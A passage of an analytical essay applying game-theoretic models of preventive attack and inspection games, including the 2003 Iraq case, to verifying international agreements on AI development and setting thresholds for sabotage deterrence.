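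The effect of a threat also depends on whether an unfinished program can help its owner fight. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the builder gets nothing from a program that the threatener attacks. In Benson and Wen (2010), *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, a state that arms in secret has the weapon ready when the attack comes, and the weapon is worth more in war than it cost. Even a state with no peacetime use for the weapon will then arm if it expects an attack, and the stronger state will attack because it expects its enemy to be armed and dangerous, so both expectations turn out to be correct. The threat then causes the arming it was supposed to prevent, so such threats are safest when made early, against programs that are still far from producing anything usable.

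In a later paper, *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, Benson and Wen (2012) compare a game in which arming is secret with one in which inspections reveal it, though the stronger state still doesn't know how badly its rival wants the weapon. Secrecy prevents both arming and attack, and suits everyone, only in a narrow set of cases. The stronger state must be only moderately worried, and the weapon must be worth building even if a war follows, but worth still more if the state that builds it never has to use it. They suggest India before its 1998 nuclear tests as an example.

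Inspections do better over most of the rest of the range. If a state would end up worse off if it armed and then had to fight, inspections can prevent both arming and war without any payment, even where the stronger state is most worried and its rival most wants the weapon. This agrees with Debs and Monteiro's result for visible programs. Benson and Wen point out that 190 countries had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections, and only four had not. That is suggestive, but states had other reasons to join, and the size of a region in a diagram is weak evidence of how often real disputes fall inside it.

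### Iraq in 2003

The United States led an invasion of Iraq on 20 March 2003 and then found no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent program to make them. The invasion is the best-known mistaken attack of recent times, and Debs and Monteiro built their theory largely to explain it. In a 2013 post on a political science blog, they argue that the main US aim was to stop a suspected nuclear program.

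Debs and Monteiro's account of the 2003 Iraq War matches the conditions for an attack without proof. A nuclear Iraq would have been safe from any attempt to overthrow its government, so the expected shift in power was large. After the easy victory of 1991, Washington expected another war to be easy too. Detection was poor, since UN inspectors had been away for nearly four years, and the September 2001 terrorist attacks had shaken American leaders' trust that their intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time. Saddam Hussein agreed to let inspectors return in September 2002, but what they found was ambiguous. North Korea, which did have a nuclear program, escaped attack because its conventional forces could have inflicted terrible damage on American allies, making war much more harmful there than in Iraq. Debs and Monteiro also think the shift in power was smaller, because the United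 States already had few options against North Korea.

They also connect the decision to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which called for treating unlikely but disastrous threats as if they were certain. In the game, attacking is worthwhile once the chance of a program exceeds C/G. A 1% chance would be enough only if the program would harm the threatener a hundred times as much as the war would. In the base example, the chance would have to exceed 56%.

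It is harder to explain why Saddam did not do more to prove that he had no weapons of mass destruction. Jelnov and colleagues treat him as a plausible high-cost builder. He thought that admitting weakness would damage him at home and tempt Iran and Israel to attack, and he expected his regime to survive whatever the Americans did. According to a study by Woods, Lacey and Williamson that Baliga and Sjöström cite, Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, but refused to remove the doubt because he thought this would encourage his enemies. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models almost exactly this predicament. One adversary is inclined to attack a state if it is weak, another if it is building up its strength, and under some conditions the state's best choice is to leave both uncertain. Benson and Wen still call Iraq an impure case, because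 it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and dealt with inspectors while obscuring what they could learn.

Jelnov and colleagues suggest that Iraq may resemble their most troubling result, an attack on a state that intelligence has correctly cleared. Iraq seems more like a false alarm, since Washington's intelligence pointed to weapons. They also think Washington was more concerned about chemical and biological weapons than nuclear ones. If so, the expected shift in power was smaller than Debs and Monteiro suppose, and the case for attacking was weaker even given what Washington believed.

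David Lake, a political scientist who had published his own analysis of the war, answered Debs and Monteiro the next day on the same blog, The Duck of Minerva. He accepted much of the model but denied that uncertainty explained the decision. Everyone in the Bush administration, he wrote, was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. If so, Washington acted like a threatener with full information, except that the information was wrong, and the model cannot explain where the mistaken belief came from. Lake argued that it also cannot explain why Saddam failed to give in when war was almost certain. His explanation is that Saddam was also addressing Iran and Iraq's Shia majority. Finally, Lake objected that the administration had badly underestimated the cost of the war, because it judged success by the removal of Saddam and gave little thought to governing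 Iraq afterwards.

Debs and Monteiro had already responded to some of this in their post disputing Lake's earlier article. They noted that Saddam had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade, so that cannot explain why war came in 2003. His strategy was to hope that France or Russia would block the invasion or, failing that, that casualties would turn the American public against it. They called this risky but not irrational. They conceded that a rationalist theory cannot explain why the Bush administration thought a nuclear Iraq would matter so much.

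Their point about timing is good, but Lake's objection about conviction is harder to answer. In both formal models, the threatener knows how often builders build and how reliable its intelligence is, so its beliefs are right on average and better intelligence leads to fewer attacks. Inspectors were back in Iraq months before the invasion, and an uncertain government should have given some weight to their failure to find a program. Washington instead demanded incontrovertible evidence of disarmament, which ambiguous results could never supply. Better detection prevents a mistaken attack only if the threatener is willing to believe a finding that there is no program. If Lake is right about the costs, Washington misjudged those too, and a realistic estimate of C might have stopped the invasion even with the same faulty intelligence.

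## Inspection games and the verification of AI programs

The models of hidden programs treat the detection probability as fixed. In practice the threatener chooses how hard to look, and looking takes money and trained people that it could use elsewhere. The builder knows this and can try to cheat when nobody is looking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the branch of game theory that deals with this problem. The field grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s and now also covers auditing and environmental surveillance. In the basic game, an inspector with limited resources checks on a party that has accepted a rule but might gain by breaking it. Here that party is the builder, and the inspector is the threatener or an international agency acting for it.

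### How often to inspect and how often to cheat

In the base example, G is 0.36, k is 0.1 and C is 0.2. Suppose the threatener loses 0.02 by inspecting, and an inspection always reveals a program if there is one. The threatener then stops the program and loses another 0.2. Without an inspection, the program finishes and the threatener loses 0.36.

| Course of play | Builder's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
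|---|---|---|
| The builder complies, no inspection | 0 | 0 |
| The builder complies, inspection | 0 | −0.02 |
| The builder cheats, no inspection | 0.26 | −0.36 |
| The builder cheats, inspection | −0.1 | −0.22 |

No fixed pair of plans is stable, just as in the small game tree when the threatener could see nothing. Each side must therefore randomize between its plans at a rate that leaves the other side indifferent between its options.

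The detection condition for hidden programs already gives the inspection rate that leaves the builder indifferent between cheating and not cheating, 72%, but each inspection now lowers the threatener's payoff by 0.02. When there is a program, inspecting reduces the threatener's loss from it by 0.16, from 0.36 to 0.2. The threatener is therefore indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the chance of cheating is 0.02/0.16, or 12.5%.

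If the builder suffers a penalty F on top of losing its program, the inspection rate becomes (G − k)/(G + F). When F is 0.36, the threatener needs to inspect only 36% of the time. The builder still cheats 12.5% of the time, because F is not part of the threatener's calculation. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, derives the same division for law enforcement, where fines determine the inspection rate, and the costs and benefits of inspecting determine the rate of cheating. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) calls this a paradox because it undermines the usual case for harsh penalties, and tries to resolve it using evolutionary game theory.

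Lowering the cost of inspections therefore reduces cheating, but making threats harsher does not. If the cost of an inspection fell to 0.01, the cheating rate would halve. If it rose above 0.16, inspecting would never be worthwhile and the builder would always cheat. A penalty that also hurts the threatener increases cheating. If punishing the builder raised the threatener's cost of acting from 0.2 to 0.26, an inspection would save the threatener only 0.1 and the builder would cheat 20% of the time.

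The result has exceptions. Franckx shows that a large change in fines can move people to a different level of compliance. The result also fails when the inspector profits from the penalty. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) gives the example of ticket checks in Munich, where the transport company keeps the fines, so a higher fine makes checking more attractive and also reduces fare-dodging. States seldom profit from punishing one another, so the result is more likely to apply to them.

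### Two periods and one inspection

An inspector usually has to spread a few visits over a long time. The mathematician Melvin Dresher modelled this problem as a game, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalises. The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection, and the builder can cheat at most once. An inspection always catches cheating in the same period but cannot detect cheating from an earlier period. The builder sees whether the inspector has come. The builder gains 1 if it cheats successfully and loses 1 if it is caught, and the inspector's payoff is the opposite.

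The table gives the builder's payoffs, depending on what happens in the first period.

| First period | The inspector comes | The inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| The builder cheats | −1 | 1 |
| The builder waits | 1 | 0 |

If the builder waits and the inspector inspects in the first period, the inspector has used its only inspection, so the builder can safely cheat in the second period and gets 1. If the builder waits and the inspector does not inspect, the inspector will certainly inspect in the second period, so the builder complies and gets 0.

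Let x be the chance that the inspector comes in the first period. The builder's expected gain is (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x, if it cheats at once and x if it waits. Both equal 1/3 when x is 1/3. If y is the chance that the builder cheats in the first period, the inspector's expected loss is 1 − 2y if it comes then and y if it stays away, so y is also 1/3. The builder therefore cheats undetected with probability 4/9, is caught with probability 1/9, and never cheats with probability 4/9. With no inspector it would have gained 1, so one visit in two periods cuts its expected gain by two-thirds.

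Coverage must be fairly high to have this much effect. Under von Stengel's general formula, the cheater's payoff over twelve periods is 0.85 with one inspection, 0.55 with three and 0.18 with six.

Von Stengel also allows repeated cheating, such as several thefts of nuclear material, the last of which completes a bomb. As long as the penalty is proportional to what is at stake each time, the best inspection schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections are left. So the inspector can follow the schedule without knowing whether it has already missed a theft, which inspectors rarely know in practice.

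Late discovery may still be useful if the inspector can undo the damage. Avenhaus describes a facility where a thorough check at the end of the year reveals any cheating, and lighter visits during the year only reveal it sooner. The cheater gains more the longer it goes unnoticed. If the harm from being caught exceeds the gain from a full year of undetected cheating, it complies even without the lighter visits. A threatener can't rely on a year-end check alone if the program might finish before then and leave the builder too strong to attack.

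### Announcing a strategy and keeping to it

The builder cheats in these games because the inspector's rate is only a best reply, which the inspector could change at any moment. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector does better if it can announce its rate and commit to it. In the one-period example, the threatener loses 0.045 on average without commitment. If it commits to inspecting slightly more than 72% of the time, the builder always complies and the threatener's only loss is from the inspections themselves, about 0.014. Commitment also makes penalties useful again. With F at 0.36, an inspection rate of 36% is enough to make the builder comply, and the threatener's loss falls to about 0.007.

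*Recursive Inspection Games* presents Maschler's version of Dresher's game, in which the inspector announces the probabilities it would have used anyway and the builder complies as long as inspections remain. With two periods and one inspection, the builder therefore complies in the first period and cheats in the second only if the inspector has already used its inspection. Suppose the inspector loses half as much from cheating it catches as from cheating it misses. Committing in advance then cuts its expected loss from 2/3 to 1/3, while the builder's expected payoff stays at 1/3.

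The promise is hard to keep because once the builder is certain to comply, every inspection looks like a waste, and an inspector short of money will be tempted to skip some. Maschler imagined a roulette wheel that decides when to inspect, and von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix an overall frequency and a public way of drawing lots. A permanent body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, probably finds keeping such a promise easier than an intelligence service that has other uses for its officers.

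### False alarms and missed violations

Real inspections can miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and a more sensitive test misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. Avenhaus shows that once false alarms are possible, guaranteed compliance is no longer stable unless the inspector can commit to a strategy in advance.

Suppose a false alarm lowers an innocent builder's payoff by 0.05 through disruption and embarrassment, and the threatener can choose between two settings. The strict setting misses 40% of programs and raises a false alarm 2% of the time. The builder then cheats, because cheating is worth 0.4 × 0.36 − 0.1 = 0.044. The sensitive setting misses 20% and raises a false alarm 15% of the time. The builder then complies, because cheating loses it 0.028 on average and complying loses it less than 0.008.

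In Avenhaus's solution, the inspector announces the least sensitive setting that still deters cheating. Every alarm is then false, because nobody cheats, but the inspector must still follow up each one. The threatener in the model by Jelnov and colleagues could not promise to follow up every alarm, which is why it sometimes ignored alarms and some builders still cheated.

The threatener's average loss from false alarms depends on how it responds to an alarm. At the sensitive setting, it loses about 0.003 if it responds with a second inspection (a loss of 0.02 each time) and 0.03 if it responds with an attack (a loss of 0.2 each time). The loss with attacks is twice the loss from running the whole inspection scheme under commitment. A threatener that can send inspectors can therefore use a much more sensitive test than one that can only attack.

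### When openness helps the attacker

A builder could avoid most of these problems by opening its facilities completely, and states seldom agree to do so. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections which reveal enough to verify an agreement may also reveal enough to help the inspecting side in a war. In their model, the threatener offers concessions if the builder doesn't arm. In each period, a builder that cheats has a chance λ of finishing its weapon, and otherwise a chance p of being found out. The builder complies if

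δ[λ + p(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλΔ − k,

where δ is the discount factor, S is the value that the agreement saves and Δ is how much better the builder would do with the new weapon than under punishment. On the left is the most it can lose by cheating, since the concessions end if the threatener finds the program or if the program succeeds and becomes visible. On the right is what it can gain.

Suppose the two states share a benefit worth 10, and an attack would be worth 6 to the threatener and 3 to the builder, so avoiding it saves 1. A newly armed builder could get 6, so Δ is 3. If δ is 0.9, λ is 0.3 and k is 0.1, p has to be at least 0.70. The agreement needs no inspectors if spies and satellites can provide that, but otherwise the builder has to allow inspections.

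The second condition is that inspections must not reveal too much about the builder's defences. If the inspectors learn enough to raise the value of an attack from 6 to more than about 6.2, the agreement can no longer give both sides as much as they could get by breaking it, and the threatener would rather use what it has learned to attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness satisfies both conditions. Coe and Vaynman also find that if openness gave the threatener no military advantage, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

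Their historical cases fit this well. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which could not have been checked without inspections. Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman also argue that Saddam obstructed the most intrusive inspections before 2003 because he expected the United States to use them to help overthrow him. This is compatible with his wish to keep Iran guessing. Either motive would have led him to obstruct inspections, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

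Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend the argument to 24 military technologies. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so inspectors can look closely without learning much else. Cyber weapons and drones are also hard to distinguish from their civilian counterparts, but they are integrated much more widely, and states have failed to agree on limits for almost every technology with both traits. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it, because inspectors would need to see the inner workings of systems that also run much of the economy and the military. They think states may do better to regulate how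 they use AI than what they possess.

Their forecast is about military uses of AI in general, many of which may need only ordinary computers. A bid for superintelligence is easier to detect if it requires enormous data centres, but an outsider would still have to find out what the computers inside were doing.

### What a rival can see of an AI program

Even without the builder's cooperation, large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, and they draw a great deal of power. But power use alone does not show that a site is running AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, a range they thought was probably too low. Above 0.1 megawatts, there were between 10,000 and 30,000. Hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses can draw as much power as the smaller data centres.

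Intelligence services can also look for network traffic typical of large training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Instruments near a site can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions and vibrations from cooling equipment. They are especially useful for underground facilities, but *How to Catch a GPU* describes them as a way to confirm a suspicion about a known site, not to search for unknown ones.

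False alarms are a serious problem when a few forbidden projects are hidden among many ordinary data centres. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 large data centres belong to forbidden projects, and that a test flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The test will flag 9 forbidden sites and about 20 ordinary ones, so more than two-thirds of the alarms will be false.

Activity inside a data centre is harder to observe, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. A better algorithm may leave no physical trace until someone uses it, and a company can run a model internally for months before releasing it. To detect these developments, a rival depends mostly on spies, intercepted communications and people willing to talk.

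In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold bases his case against deterring superintelligence on these gaps. He argues that MAIM relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres, when new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. If the United States saw China stockpiling advanced chips, it might sabotage what was really a national cloud-computing service. It might also overlook a new kind of model that needed no unusual hardware. His main example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after developing it for considerably less than American companies had spent on comparable models. Senior American officials said they were surprised.

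Arnold also thinks progress may come too quickly for intelligence services to notice and respond in time, and it is spread over many companies and sites. He counted at least a dozen American labs working on the most advanced models. Watching them all requires a great deal of espionage, which is risky because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can also steal it. The builder has good reason to spread false information that makes its program look less advanced than it is.

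R1 shows that a rival can catch up cheaply and unexpectedly. It is weaker evidence that a rival could pull far ahead unnoticed, because DeepSeek was catching up and published the model itself. But Arnold's argument about algorithms doesn't depend on that example. In the detection condition, a cheaper program lowers both k and p, and both changes make hiding more attractive.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Without it, they argue, frightened states would still spy on and threaten each other, but with less communication and fewer agreed limits. MAIM includes proposals for transparency and verification, which could in time supplement espionage. They expect states to accept verification only when they have a strong reason to, and think the threat of sabotage would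 provide one. They also note that most projections put months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger of acting on bad information would exist without MAIM, but this doesn't show that MAIM would deter anyone. Deterring a bid for lasting dominance takes near-perfect detection, and they do not claim that espionage alone can provide it. Their case therefore depends a good deal on verification, where Coe and Vaynman's problem applies again. A government that expects sabotage has good reason to fear that inspectors will collect information a rival could use to target its data centres.

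### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Several groups worked out verification methods in 2025 and 2026. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers ways to establish where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether the results of a model's tests are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification, some on the chips, some elsewhere in the data centre and some based on staff, so that a rival need not rely on any single layer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds interviews and whistleblowers, because building and running a data centre takes many people, from researchers to air-conditioning engineers. It also considers tracking chips through updates to their built-in software, but only as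 a supplement.

| Method | What the threatener would learn | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and signals intelligence | Where large sites are, and some hints of what they do | Nobody's |
| Chip tracking | Where the chips are | Chip makers and owners |
| Physical sensors in a data centre | Roughly how much computing takes place | The builder's |
| Network taps | What data enters and leaves | The builder's |
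| Repeating part of a declared computation | Whether the builder described it truthfully | The builder's |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Undeclared projects, and perhaps new methods | Individual employees' |

The most ambitious hardware proposal is to build verification into the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with an added processor that can produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. A rival could then check a chip's compliance with the agreed rules without sending inspectors to the data centre.

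Both sides would have to trust the added processor. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and expect states to worry about similar hidden flaws in chips. Rival states could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other, or each bloc could supply its own processor, with the chip locking itself if the two processors gave different results.

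Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining a random sample of one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of sampling at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 5,000 it would be over 99%, and with 100 only about 10%. Random sampling is therefore likely to catch large-scale cheating but likely to miss small-scale cheating. It is also the kind of strategy Maschler recommended, since the inspectors can announce the rate in advance without losing anything.

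In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing network taps on every data connection between a group of AI computers and the outside world. The taps would not require a processor that both sides trust. They would record a short mathematical fingerprint of everything that passes. An auditor could later ask for the original data behind any fingerprint, and a secure facility would check that data against the rules without revealing its contents. The builder couldn't substitute other data, because the fingerprint would no longer match. The aim is to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of an undeclared project. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

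If such devices worked as intended, they would ease the conflict between transparency and security. A rival could check compliance without seeing the builder's models, and might learn little that would help it attack. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI would then apply less strongly, because they assume that verification means disclosure. However, taps only cover the sites where they are installed, and the builder would still have to reveal where those sites are.

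The hardware methods also depend on the builder needing a lot of hardware. They can show where chips are and how the builder uses them, but they do not detect new ideas, such as better algorithms. If better algorithms reduced the number of illicit chips a forbidden project needed from 5,000 to 100, the chance of detection with Aarne and Petrie's factory sample would fall from almost certain to one in ten. The threatener would again depend mainly on spies and whistleblowers.

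## Where to set the threshold, and when to strike

A threatener has to decide how much progress it will tolerate, however good its information. It can't attack every laboratory that might one day contribute to a weapon, and a builder can't respect a line it doesn't know about. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which discusses mutual threats of sabotage as one possible future for AI, gives three requirements for a red line: rivals must be able to monitor the forbidden activity, the threatener must communicate the line clearly, and the activity must be related to what the threatener wants to prevent. These requirements are hard to meet together because the activities easiest to see, such as putting up large buildings, tend to come early and serve many harmless purposes, while the most dangerous work comes late and often happens indoors.

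### Too early or too late

In the base example, the threatener loses 0.36 if the rival finishes its program and 0.2 if the threatener attacks. Suppose it threatens to attack at an early activity, and only 30% of the programs that get that far would produce a weapon. Leaving one alone then means an average loss of 0.3 × 0.36, or about 0.11. That is less than the loss from attacking, so the threat is not believable. It becomes believable only if more than about 56% of the programs that reach the chosen activity would finish. A government that attacked at the early activity anyway would mostly destroy programs that would never have produced a weapon. This is a real danger, since many of the targeted nuclear programs covered in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under international safeguards.

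A threshold set late in a rival's program leaves too little time to act. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, estimates that after reliably discovering a program, the United States would need at least a few months to decide on and carry out a limited campaign, and about a year for a full invasion. If a program close to completion has a 25% chance of finishing in any given year, it has that same chance of finishing while the threatener spends a year preparing, and a 13% chance if preparation takes six months.

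Waiting can also make the threat less believable if an unfinished program already benefits the builder. Suppose the threatener's loss of 0.36 comes in two equal steps, and an attack can't reverse a completed step. After the first step, the threatener has only 0.18 left to lose, which is less than it would lose by attacking, so it will tolerate the second step too. A threatener that looks ahead must therefore set its threshold before the first step, while it still has the full 0.36 to lose.

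### Advancing to just below the line

A builder that knows where the line is can advance to just below it, as Iran did by enriching uranium to just short of weapons grade. This position has some value in itself. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* takes a middle view, that being able to make a bomb without having assembled one can increase a state's influence but can also cause instability. Some analysts go further and regard this ability as an effective substitute for a weapon. Progress may also improve the terms a builder can later get for stopping. In a later paper on nuclear deals, Bas and Coe argue that a state will refuse an early offer if it expects a generous one late in its program.

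A builder that stays just below the line may be doing what the threatener wanted, provided that the remaining work would take longer than the threatener needs to react. But the builder can often shorten the remaining work without crossing the line. Suppose the line leaves twelve months of work and the threatener needs six months to notice a violation and act. If the builder does enough permitted work to cut the remaining time to four months, the line no longer protects the threatener. The threatener must then either accept this or move the line, which punishes a builder that complied. A vaguer line would make it riskier for the builder to advance this far, but it would also make accidental crossings more likely.

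### Waiting until a program seems nearly finished

The models of hidden programs gave the threatener one chance to detect a program. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe let the threatener watch for as long as it likes. A program has an early and a late stage. In each period, an early-stage program has a chance ε of reaching the late stage, and a late-stage program has a chance λ of finishing. A program can do both in one period. At the start of each period, the threatener learns the program's stage with probability σ and otherwise learns nothing. A finished weapon is immediately visible to everyone, for instance through a test explosion.

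If a late-stage program is worth attacking, the threatener attacks as soon as it learns that the program has reached that stage, and waits if it learns that the program is still in the early stage. If it learns nothing, waiting delays the losses of war and may bring reassuring news, but the builder may finish in the meantime.

To decide, the threatener has to judge how far the program has come. Each silent period gives it two pieces of evidence that point in opposite directions. The builder has had more time to reach the late stage, but it has not finished, which suggests that it may still be in the early one. Let i be the number of silent periods since the threatener last knew that the program was in the early stage. The probability that the program has since reached the late stage without finishing is

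S = Σ (1 − ε)^(i−j) × ε × (1 − λ)^j, summed over j from 1 to i.

Each term describes a program that stayed in the early stage for i − j periods, then advanced, and then failed to finish j times. The probability that the program never left the early stage is (1 − ε)^i. The threatener's belief that it faces a late-stage program is therefore

S / [(1 − ε)^i + S].

If ε is 0.2 and λ is 0.25, S is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 after one silent period. The chance that the program is still in the early stage is 0.8, so the belief is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.8), or about 0.16.

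| Silent periods | Belief that the program is in the late stage | Chance that it finishes in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 13% |
| Limit | 0.75 | 20% |

The payoffs determine how sure the threatener must be that the program has reached the late stage before attacking. If its threshold is 0.4, it attacks after four silent periods. If its threshold is 0.8, it never attacks on silence alone, because its belief never rises above 0.75. The early stage is harder to get through than the late one, so a program that has not finished may well still be in the early stage. If the chances of getting through the two stages were swapped, the belief would climb towards certainty and pass 0.8 after eleven silent periods.

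About 59% of the attacks after four silent periods would hit a program still in the early stage. "Premature" describes these wars better than "mistaken," Bas and Coe's term, because the builder, unlike Iraq in 2003, is trying to get the weapon.

Much of what happens in this model is luck. A program may finish earlier than anyone expects, as Coe says the Soviet program of 1945 to 1949 did. Or suspicion may build into a crisis that ends when the threatener learns that the program has made little progress, as he thinks happened with Iraq in the 1990s. Since the same policy can lead to either result, a single success or failure is weak evidence of whether the threatener chose its threshold well.

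The threat in this model also doesn't deter the builder, which keeps working whenever it can unless the two states have made a deal. In Debs and Monteiro's game, a builder that expected an attack didn't invest because the attack would have wasted its investment. Bas and Coe assume that the program costs nothing, and their threatener reacts to progress but not to effort, so the builder gains nothing by holding back. Their threshold determines when the threatener strikes. For the builder to stop, the program would have to be expensive, or the threatener would have to reward restraint or punish the attempt itself.

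### How slowing or watching a program can backfire

Bas and Coe also find that measures meant to prevent a state from getting a weapon can make it more likely to get one. Suppose σ is 0.2 and the threatener attacks when its belief reaches 0.4. With the chances used above, the builder eventually finishes 35% of the time. Now suppose export controls make the early stage harder, so that ε falls from 0.2 to 0.15. If the threatener still attacked after four silent periods, the builder would finish only 29% of the time. But the threatener's belief now takes eight silent periods to reach 0.4, and the extra time raises the builder's chance of finishing to 53%.

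In return, the threatener's chance of attacking at all falls from 65% to 47%, and its chance of attacking prematurely falls from 27% to 9%. This calculation keeps the threatener's required belief at 0.4, whereas in the full model it would change as well. Bas and Coe find the perverse effect only when the delay is large enough to change how long the threatener waits. A smaller delay makes the builder less likely to finish. Their claim that the perverse effect is the usual result rests on simulations.

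Better monitoring can backfire too. If the threatener attacks after a single silent period, the builder finishes with probability

ελ / [1 − (1 − ε)σ].

With the original chances, this probability rises from 5.4% when σ is 0.1 to 8.3% when σ is 0.5. With such a nervous threatener, most programs are still in the early stage when news arrives, so the news usually reassures the threatener and gives the builder more time. For a threatener that never attacks on silence alone, the probability is λ / (λ + σ − λσ), which falls from 77% to 40% over the same range. Better monitoring therefore reduces proliferation most when the threatener is already patient. It also makes premature attacks less likely by a threatener willing to attack on silence.

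### What the historical cases show

Bas and Coe tested whether states wait to attack until a program seems close to success. They divided the history of nuclear programs into episodes, starting a new one whenever a program effectively had to begin again, as Iraq's did after Israel's raid in 1981. The test covers 22 episodes. For data on attacks carried out or seriously considered, they corrected and extended an existing dataset. They counted a program as close to success if the earliest likely date in the US intelligence estimate was four years away or less. They relied mostly on American estimates, even when the likely attacker was another state.

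Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that the published test found an attack in about 6% of cases where a program was nearing success and 1.9% of cases where it was not. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. The article counts 219 cases, presumably individual years, since there were only 22 episodes.

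The difference in how often governments seriously considered attacking is stronger evidence than the difference in how often they attacked, because there were at most a dozen attacks. Even so, the estimates may not have caused governments to consider attacking. Bas and Coe note that the United States generally pays less attention to the programs of friendly states, so hostility could explain both the close watching and the consideration of attack. Without declassified records, they also had to assume that governments seriously considered attacking Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2003 and 2005, though dropping these cases did not change the overall result.

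Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 fit the theory less well. Coe's dissertation cites both as cases where the threatener struck when it learned that a program had reached the late stage. The later paper's appendix puts both programs in the early stage, because neither state had finished a suitable reactor. If the appendix is right, two of the best-known preventive attacks came earlier than the model predicts. Israel may have set its threshold at the reactor, which a threatener can see and destroy more easily than the work that follows.

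### When information arrives late

In Bas and Coe's model, the threatener often learns nothing, but what it does learn is always up to date. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, consider information that is accurate but old. In their model, two AI firms choose how fast to develop their technology. If the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can advance only as fast as safety research does, or they can race. Each firm sees the other's new capabilities only after a fixed lag, L, when the other puts them into use. The firms cannot sabotage each other, so each can only threaten to race as well.

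If a firm secretly starts racing and its rival finds out after a lag L, the firm gains a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. So when the danger is moderate, the firms hold back only if the lag is no longer than some limit. If the danger is too small, they won't hold back however short the lag is, and if it is great enough, they can hold back at any lag.

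Suppose each firm's profits rise at rate 2 with its own capability and fall at rate 1 with its rival's, the discount rate is 3, and g is 0.5. Suppose also that disaster strikes at a constant rate of 0.75 whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.40 to each firm by Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. Racing is worth 0.36 if the rival responds at once and 0.44 if the rival never finds out. Restraint therefore breaks down when the lag before the rival responds exceeds 0.27 in the model's units of time. If the disaster rate were 0.9, restraint would survive a lag of up to 0.61.

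A lag in detecting cheating would matter differently if the firms could sabotage each other. If the rival responds by racing, the cheater keeps its lead, so even a modest lead can make cheating worthwhile. An attack might wipe out that lead, in which case secret progress would be decisive only if the cheater finished, or became too strong to attack, before its rival found out. A shorter lag helps the side that is holding back in both cases. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on models it has not yet released.

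Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows that faster information can also do harm. In its model, firms can stop for good, and each learns of the other's decision after a random delay. Long delays can lead both to race until disaster strikes. But if each firm also suspects that the other might never stop, moderately faster news can prevent both from stopping early, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, and faster news shortens that wait. Bas and Coe's threatener also waits longer when it expects better information.

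### What an AI threshold could refer to

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a threat against "destabilizing" AI projects. They call defining the thresholds for escalation a "wicked" problem, an open-ended one with ambiguous requirements, where each attempted solution can create new difficulties. The main candidates for a threshold are the amount of computing power a project uses, what its models can do, and the kind of work the builder uses them for.

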